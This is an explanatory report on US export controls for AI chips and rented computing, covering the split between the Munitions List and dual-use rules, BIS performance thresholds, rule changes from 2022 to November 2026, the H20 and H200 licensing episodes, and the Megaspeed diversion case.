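# US export controls on AI computing: whether they treat AI as a weapon, and who controls computing power

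## What are export controls, and how does US law separate weapons from dual-use goods?

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States applies them to missiles and fighter aircraft, and also to things that civilian customers buy far more often than armies do, such as machine tools, encryption software and powerful computers. Since October 2022 it has applied them to the specialised chips that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. In 2026 it extended them to two named AI models, for less than three weeks, and then, from 19 November, to some of the computing that foreign data centres rent out over the internet.

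American law regulates weapons under one system and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, under another. AI chips fall under the dual-use system. So the claim that these steps show the United States now treats AI as a weapon has to rest on more than the chips' legal category. Whether that claim holds, and who ends up controlling computing power as a result, depends on how the two systems work in practice.

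### Why the controls fall on chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as three technical inputs to AI. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Training takes more computation than any other part of development. Running the finished model also takes compute, since every answer needs its own calculations and a popular model runs in many copies at once. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers started to train AI on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally developed for graphics. Most of what people now call "AI chips" are data-centre descendants of those GPUs. A large project often needs thousands of them in one data centre, along with enough electricity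 to run them.

Compute is the only one of the three inputs that is physical. An algorithm can leave the country in a published paper or with an engineer who knows it, and a trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. But only one company at a time can have a given chip. Officials can count chips and measure their performance, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues also point out that a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that fabrication depends on. This concentration probably matters most for export controls, because refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can order the same thing elsewhere.

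The same paper lists several weaknesses in the argument. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and some specialised systems, including military ones, need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Blocking a chip's export doesn't stop a customer abroad from renting it over a network. Chinese companies have used cloud services this way, according to reports that *AI Export Controls* relies on. That paper, from the think tank American Action Forum, covers two bills that aimed to close such gaps.

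### The Munitions List and the Commerce list

The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons. Under its licensing section, in title 22 of the U.S. Code, the President designates "defense articles and defense services", which make up the United States Munitions List. The State Department issues export licences for them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

Dual-use goods come under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for them, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR contain their own list, the Commerce Control List, which includes the AI chips. They exclude anything that the State Department alone controls under the ITAR (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), so guides for exporters, such as Mondaq's *Export Jurisdiction and Classification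 Quick Reference Guide*, usually advise checking the Munitions List first.

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (BIS) |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Every listed item, unless the regulations exempt it | Certain combinations of item, destination, buyer and use |
| Registration | Makers, exporters and importers must register and pay a fee | No general duty to register |
| Taking an item off the list | President must give Congress 30 days' notice | BIS amends its regulations |
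| Maximum criminal penalty, per violation | $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both | $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both |
| Maximum civil penalty in the statute, per violation | $1.2 million or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater | $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater |

The criminal penalties are identical under the two statutes, and for large AI orders the civil penalties are too. On a $50 million order of servers, a civil penalty of twice the order's value is $100 million under either statute, which makes the fixed sums irrelevant. Those sums rise with inflation; Stony Brook University lists $308,901 for dual-use violations in 2021/2022. BIS can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting controlled goods, which may be the worse threat for a chip maker.

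A bigger difference is that a Munitions List item can't be exported until the State Department approves it, while goods under the EAR may generally leave unless there is a reason to stop them. Before approving an export, State Department officials must consider whether it would contribute to an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely. The EAR covers a huge range of American products, but a product that isn't on the Commerce list gets the catch-all label EAR99 and normally ships without a licence. BIS requires one only when the item, destination, buyer or purpose gives it a reason to.

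It is less clear who decides on the Commerce side than the names suggest. The American Action Forum notes that the State, Defense and Energy departments often take part in licensing. In its press release on the November 2026 rule on rented computing, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. That is an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule, and it suggests that officials outside the bureau now make at least some of the main decisions about AI chips.

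The Commerce list includes some items that are weapons in the ordinary sense, so the presence of AI chips on it doesn't by itself mean they aren't weapons under the law. The list covers some firearms, and its group of entries known as the 600 series includes military vessels. The arms statute itself refers to "major defense equipment" on the Commerce list.

Under the ITAR, an American needs authorisation to help a foreigner develop a weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this holds even when the help involves an AI system that is not itself export-controlled. In that case the State Department regulates the assistance rather than the AI.

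How BIS uses its powers, including whom it refuses, why, and how far from American soil, is better evidence on whether the controls treat AI as a weapon. Its stated reasons are heavily military. BIS justifies its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on the grounds that rented computing can train models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", with examples ranging from weapons of mass destruction to disinformation. Yet the same rule exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, even for Chinese customers, an exemption that a weapons rule would hardly need.

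### What counts as an export

US export controls can still apply to goods after they leave the country. The EAR cover re-exports, which are shipments "from one foreign country to another" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A server legally exported from Texas to Germany may need a new American licence before its German owner can sell it to a firm in Malaysia. Handing an item over to someone else within the same foreign country, a "transfer (in-country)", can also require a licence.

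An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. BIS's *Export*, a section of the EAR, defines the term to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a chip designer in California shows controlled design files to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, BIS treats that as an export to China. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical applicants for deemed export licences.

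According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every one the person has held. An Iranian engineer who became Canadian is treated as Canadian under the rules for a dual-use chip, but as both Iranian and Canadian under the rules for a missile part.

### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose a company in Texas sells a few hundred AI servers to a data-centre operator in Frankfurt. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces the exporter's task to establishing five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

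The company first has to know whose rules apply. The servers aren't on the Munitions List, so the State Department doesn't control their export, and goods that ship from Texas are subject to the EAR. If the company had assembled the servers in Taiwan and sent them straight to Frankfurt, they would probably still be subject to the EAR. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* apply the EAR to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major components are the direct product of such technology or software. This makes chip controls possible, since factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips and many of those chips never enter the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule kept the FDP rules' worldwide scope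 for advanced computing.

The next step is to classify the servers. Every entry on the Commerce list has a code. The relevant ones are 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and the ".z" paragraphs of other entries for products that contain such chips but would otherwise be classified elsewhere on the list (Holland & Knight, 2026). Which code applies depends on performance thresholds, chiefly a measure that BIS calls total processing performance (TPP). The company can classify the servers itself or ask BIS to do it. A company that misclassifies them is still liable.

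The exporter next checks the destination. For most goods, this means finding the country on a chart, where an "X" in the relevant column means that a licence is necessary. For AI chips, BIS writes the destinations into the rule. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries covered before November 2026. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Germany isn't on the list. If the Frankfurt operator were in Kuala Lumpur, the company would need a licence at this point, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States.

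Even if the buyer is in Germany, the exporter must check who owns it. A licence is required anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) confirmed this in guidance of 31 May, after exporters asked whether the requirement still stood. D:5 includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are not usually seen as AI rivals. So the dual-use system relies on arms embargoes to decide which countries' companies face the strictest chip rules. The exporter must also check whether the buyer is on BIS's lists of restricted companies and people.

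Even if nothing so far has required a licence, an end-use control can require one because of what the buyer will do with the servers. BIS introduced the first end-use controls in the early 1990s for widely available goods that could help make missiles or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They apply to any item, listed or not, if the exporter has "knowledge" of such a use. CSET stresses that this term is broad, covering a high probability as well as certainty, and that an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. Since November 2026 a similar control has applied to AI chips bound for any data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, so the Texas company now has to ask the Frankfurt operator about its customers.

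For ordinary goods, an exporter may generally take the buyer's word unless there are "red flags". BIS gives the examples of an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a customer who turns down installation that the price already includes, and 120-volt equipment ordered for a country that uses 220 volts. For AI servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of the checks that the data centre runs on its customers, and a refusal to provide them is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

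BIS can also tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, even when the published rules would not require one. It usually does this with an "is-informed" letter, which binds the company that receives it and requires no public rule. CSET gave a hypothetical example that now seems more plausible than it once did. A foreign company plans to send an American AI model abroad, and BIS fears that the recipient could use it to develop a missile. BIS tells the company that it needs a licence, which BIS would then probably refuse.

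If the Frankfurt operator passes every check, the servers ship without a licence. The company files the export data electronically, puts a destination control statement on the invoice, and keeps its records for five years. An operator that starts renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese company after delivery needs BIS's authorisation for the change, even though the servers haven't moved.

If the operator turns out to have a parent in Shenzhen, the company must find a licence exception that fits, apply for a licence or drop the sale. BIS judges applications under a licence review policy, such as a presumption of denial, where it starts out expecting to refuse, or case-by-case review, where it weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption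 of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence for these chips, but their chance of getting one changed.

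## Which AI chips are controlled, and how has the line moved since 2022?

An AI chip needs an export licence if it scores above a limit on a formula that BIS sets. BIS rewrote the formula in 2023 and bypassed it in 2025, both times because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, had built a product for China that scored just below the limit. As of December 2026, the limit covers practically every chip a company would choose for a new AI data centre. BIS refuses licences for buyers in China by default unless the chip is an older one such as Nvidia's H200.

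### How BIS scores a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits the numbers have). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It can also do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same result. The score includes bit length so that chips using numbers of different lengths can be compared.

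The second score is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for the Chinese market, has the same area but does only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is about 2.9.

The thresholds date from October 2023. Export Compliance Daily and a law firm's client alert, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, set them out. A data-centre chip that meets any one row of this table is controlled:

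| Test | TPP | Performance density | H100 (15,840; 19.5) | H20 (2,368; 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier (3A090.a), first test | 4,800 or more | any | Meets it | Misses |
| Upper tier, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Meets it | Misses |
| Lower tier (3A090.b), first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | – | Misses by 32 points of TPP |
| Lower tier, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | – | Misses by 0.3 of density |

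The H100 reaches more than three times the upper limit. The H20 comes within about 1% of the lower limit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

BIS added the density test to stop companies from getting around the TPP limit with smaller chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Data centres link thousands of chips together anyway, so a customer could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the limit of 4,800. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.5 and it would be controlled under the second test. Making the chip bigger doesn't help much either. To get below the lower tier's density of 1.6, a chip with a TPP of 3,960 would need nearly 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of an H100.

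### October 2022: speed and links

The original rule was easier to avoid because it covered a chip only if it met two thresholds at once. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, required a licence to send either to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. The first threshold was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated much as it now calculates TPP. The second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast links matter for training because the thousands of chips sharing the work must keep passing results to one another.

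BIS had already sent is-informed letters to certain American chip and tool makers, and the rule turned the contents of those letters into general law, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) describes.

Besides finished chips, the rule restricted chipmaking equipment, items for Chinese supercomputers, and work by Americans that helps Chinese factories make advanced chips. A Chinese firm that designs an advanced AI chip using certain American software also needs a US licence to send the design from China to a factory abroad. BIS left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement, so it placed no new limit on Chinese engineers who worked on such chips inside American companies. BIS (2023) extended the controls to Macau the following January.

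Since a chip had to cross both thresholds to be controlled, slowing down its links was enough to avoid the controls. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which kept almost all the AI computing speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at about 400 gigabytes per second. It could sell both in China without a licence.

Even a handful of these chips may have been useful for military purposes. CNBC reported in December 2026 that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang had trained an image-analysis model on 16 A800s, and linked the company's technology to Iranian surveillance of American bases. Nvidia replied that it had not sold the A800 since 2023, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*, and nobody has established when Chang Guang bought the chips. Sixteen chips fit into two servers, and a rule meant to limit the training of very large models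 would do little to stop a project that small, even if its thresholds were perfect.

### October 2023: a new formula

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the control-list entry for chips. It dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and introduced total processing performance (TPP) and performance density as criteria. It also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries, so exporters no longer had to work out for themselves which other products "meet or exceed" the chip thresholds.

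The two tiers in the table come from this rule. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the upper tier as covering the most powerful data-centre chips and the lower tier as covering weaker chips that could still train large AI systems. BIS exempted some gaming chips not meant for data centres, and for some others it accepted advance notice from the exporter instead of a licence application.

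BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to its country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, because chips could reach China through other countries. These groups make up most of the roughly 40 countries to which chip exports needed a licence before November 2026.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new formula, with about 85% less TPP than the H100. But neither TPP nor density includes memory speed. The H20 can read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. A chip running a finished model for users often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better at that job than you would expect from its TPP.

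### December 2024: memory and chipmaking

In its next big rule, BIS left the chip thresholds unchanged and targeted what China would need to make its own AI chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip, and on more types of chipmaking equipment. New foreign-direct product rules covered some equipment made abroad, including machines containing essential chips that nobody could have made without American technology. BIS named Chinese companies in a companion rule the same day.

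In a smaller change, BIS stated that when software or hardware needs a licence key to work, the key falls under the same control as the product it unlocks. A Chinese chip designer therefore can't keep a restricted American design program running by renewing the key.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set new rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs and for the firms that package those chips. Both must now presume that certain advanced chips belong in the upper tier and are meant for data centres, unless the designer is approved or authorised or they can show otherwise. For a chip from an unfamiliar designer, the factory therefore starts from this presumption rather than from the formula. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left some designers with fewer ways to overcome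 the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The H20 was still below every threshold in the published rule, but the instruction was aimed at Nvidia alone, so this time the company had no formula to design around.

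The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell such chips in China if the government took 15% of the sales. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) called this an "unusual deal". Licensing is meant to decide whether a sale is safe, and giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't make a sale safer. The deal was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

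It doesn't seem to have brought Nvidia much business. After Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Republican senators that December, one of them, Mike Rounds, said the company wasn't selling chips in China. Huang told reporters that Chinese customers would not accept degraded chips.

### January 2026: the H200 becomes possible

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in calculations per second but has more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products at the time.

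BIS put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026, in the revision that introduced case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, exceed both limits. The bandwidth limit also closes the gap that the H20 had exposed.

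To sell H200s to a Chinese company, Nvidia must certify, among other things, that the sale won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a better generation for American users. It must also show that the total computing power of the H200s it has sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. A chip designed only for China, like the H20, would have a quota of zero because it has no American sales. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit it, as it has done with earlier rules.

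Under the security conditions, Nvidia must confirm that the chips aren't for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no such users will have remote access to them. It must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and protects the building that houses the chips. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, Nvidia must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Renters need BIS's permission to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. This condition is unusual because it restricts the chips' output as well as the chips themselves.

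An independent laboratory must check every shipment before export, but it can test just a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. BIS and other agencies decide each application case by case, and they can reject one that meets all these conditions. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

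BIS doesn't mention the 25% tariff in this rule, but the rule supports it. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so an application to ship an H200 straight from the factory in Taiwan to Shenzhen would still face a presumption of denial. Each chip therefore goes from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25% import duty before the chip leaves for China, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes. The 15% share probably became a tariff because an import duty raises no question about taxing exports.

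BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers located outside China and the other D:5 countries. Under the January policy, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

### What was licensed and what arrived

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had arrived, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Ten companies buying the maximum would receive 750,000 chips. Three people told The Information, in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had pressed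 staff to speed up approvals.

Beijing was holding up the sales. In January, Chinese officials had reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It was also reportedly worried that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States for the American government to collect its 25% cut, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* (2026).

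In July the United States was licensing more buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips in China, but deliveries remained negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, when China began to issue import licences case by case. By then the United States was thought to allow each buyer as many as 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For many of those chips that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

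Reuters counted about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed Hopper chips, not only H200s. The figure also can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 a chip, and an H200 costs many times that.

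On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, but she gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had already largely refused to accept delivery, The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Nvidia had told the Securities and Exchange Commission in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Since May, then, Chinese import policy has kept out far more H200s than American export policy has.

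By contrast, some of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips have reached China without US approval. The Trump administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell them there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Loan documents reviewed by Bloomberg placed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and a second Blackwell server in a Shanghai data centre, The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports. This is too little evidence to estimate the total, but American officials believe the trade in diverted Nvidia products is worth billions of dollars. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was going on.

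### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the 2022 chip controls by writing that China was using advanced computing to improve its "military decision making, planning, and logistics", to run autonomous military systems, and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI to surveil its citizens. BIS gave the same reasons in 2023, when it set new thresholds to catch weaker chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". A later BIS press release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, described both rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

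By December 2024 BIS's objections had widened to include China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. BIS still tied this effort to the Chinese military, but some of its reasons for the memory controls would apply to AI anywhere, such as AI making it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

By contrast, the stated aims of the January 2026 rule are to maintain American technological superiority and to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's and to prevent the sales from using up factory capacity that American customers need. Military uses appear only among the things an exporter must rule out. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is an argument about market share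 as much as security.

The January rule is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote in 2022. When it explained its limits on Americans who help Chinese chipmakers, BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it difficult to tell what an item was really for, so rules that depended on the exporter's knowledge didn't work well. The January rule depends on that knowledge, because Nvidia has to certify that a Chinese buyer, and everyone who rents from that buyer, has no military purpose. BIS may think that screening and customer lists make such a promise more reliable than it was in 2022, or that a chip 18 months behind the best is worth the risk, but it doesn't argue for either in the rule. When BIS moved against rented computing ten months later, its reasons were mostly military again.

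## How did the controls reach computing rented through data centres?

Until November 2026, a company in Shenzhen that couldn't buy an Nvidia H100 could usually rent one. Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to sell such chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, so the company's subsidiary in Malaysia couldn't buy them either. But a Malaysian data-centre operator with no Chinese parent could import the chips without a licence and rent them to the company over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that the EAR didn't cover the sale of computing capacity because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

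The advice follows from the definition of an export. The renter sends data to the data centre and gets back a trained model or a model's answers, while the chips stay where they are. BIS does count the release of controlled technology as an export, but a customer who runs programs on a chip learns nothing about how to make one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where the world's AI data centres would be. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the rule would have treated three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could have used an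 exemption. BIS would have presumed denial for the most sensitive countries. For much of the rest of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, it would have presumed approval until a country reached a cap on the computing power it could import.

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large data-centre operators could apply for a standing approval instead of a licence for each shipment. An American or allied company with the broadest approval could build anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere, such as Malaysia. A narrower approval let companies from other countries build in specified places up to a specified size.

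The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It dealt with renting mostly indirectly. BIS would have approved the owners of large data centres and limited how many chips each country held, leaving less unsupervised computing for Chinese companies to rent. The drawback was that dozens of friendly countries would have needed American permission to build data centres.

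Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American allies and partners, according to Morrison Foerster. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the warnings BIS issued at the same time. If a cloud provider trained AI models for a Chinese company, its suppliers should treat that as a red flag for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model which could support such uses risked being added to the Entity List, BIS's list of companies that need a licence for American goods. Renting computing power for ordinary commercial use still needed no licence.

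The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Because it had rewritten parts of the older chip controls, exporters couldn't tell whether BIS still required a licence for Chinese-owned companies outside China. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. BIS softened the guidance for genuine data-centre operators that already had the chips by letting them continue to use the chips "until further notice", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) reports. The guidance covered who could receive chips, and it didn't change the position of the Malaysian operator and its tenant from Shenzhen.

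### Megaspeed

A data centre that rents to Chinese companies can also be good cover for smuggling, because it has an ordinary reason to import thousands of chips and the exporter rarely sees what happens to them later. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, smuggled chips this way.

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 by buying the Singapore unit of a Shenzhen video-game company's overseas arm, according to Infobae's *Caso Nvidia* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Earlier that year the United States had put Inspur, a Chinese server maker and one of Nvidia's largest partners in China, on the Entity List for allegedly helping the Chinese military. Several of Inspur's customers then turned to Century Huatong, a Chinese games company that invested in data centres. Its executives planned to buy an offshore shell company, which became Megaspeed,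 and present it as a cloud provider. Inspur's partly controlled subsidiary in California, which wasn't on the Entity List, renamed itself Aivres and kept buying from Nvidia.

Between December 2024 and December 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of hardware from an American manufacturer, according to trade data in the same investigation. Assuming each chip cost $50,000, including its server, that would be about 90,000 chips. Many of them allegedly crossed several borders into China, where they sold for several times the retail price. Indonesian police searched another Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks with the GPUs missing.

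The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Singapore had begun investigating possible false declarations about servers in February 2025 (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). But the department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) says that the listing also covered six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and that BIS will presume that any application for a licence to supply them should be denied.

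By then the case was a political scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Beijing calls the spying allegation baseless, and Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules. Alibaba, which owns one of the six other companies, called its listing a mistake. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that an Entity List entry is a trade measure and doesn't prove a crime.

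Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed or Alice Huang by early December. HeadTopics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando de chips Nvidia*, which relays CNN's reporting, says that prosecutors were still weighing how directly Huang had taken part, and that the Justice Department treats Nvidia as a victim. The closest thing to a test case is in New York, where prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with using an outside company and forged documents to sell servers with restricted Nvidia chips to unauthorised buyers. Super Micro says that Megaspeed was never its customer.

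Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Meeks said Huang had not specifically said that the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)).

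All of this was already illegal before the November rule, because sending controlled chips to China without a licence has been an offence since 2022. If Speedmatrix did so, a limit on renting would not have caught it. A licence requirement for exports to Malaysia might have, because BIS could have asked questions before the servers left.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* links the rule to his resignation. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. It also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

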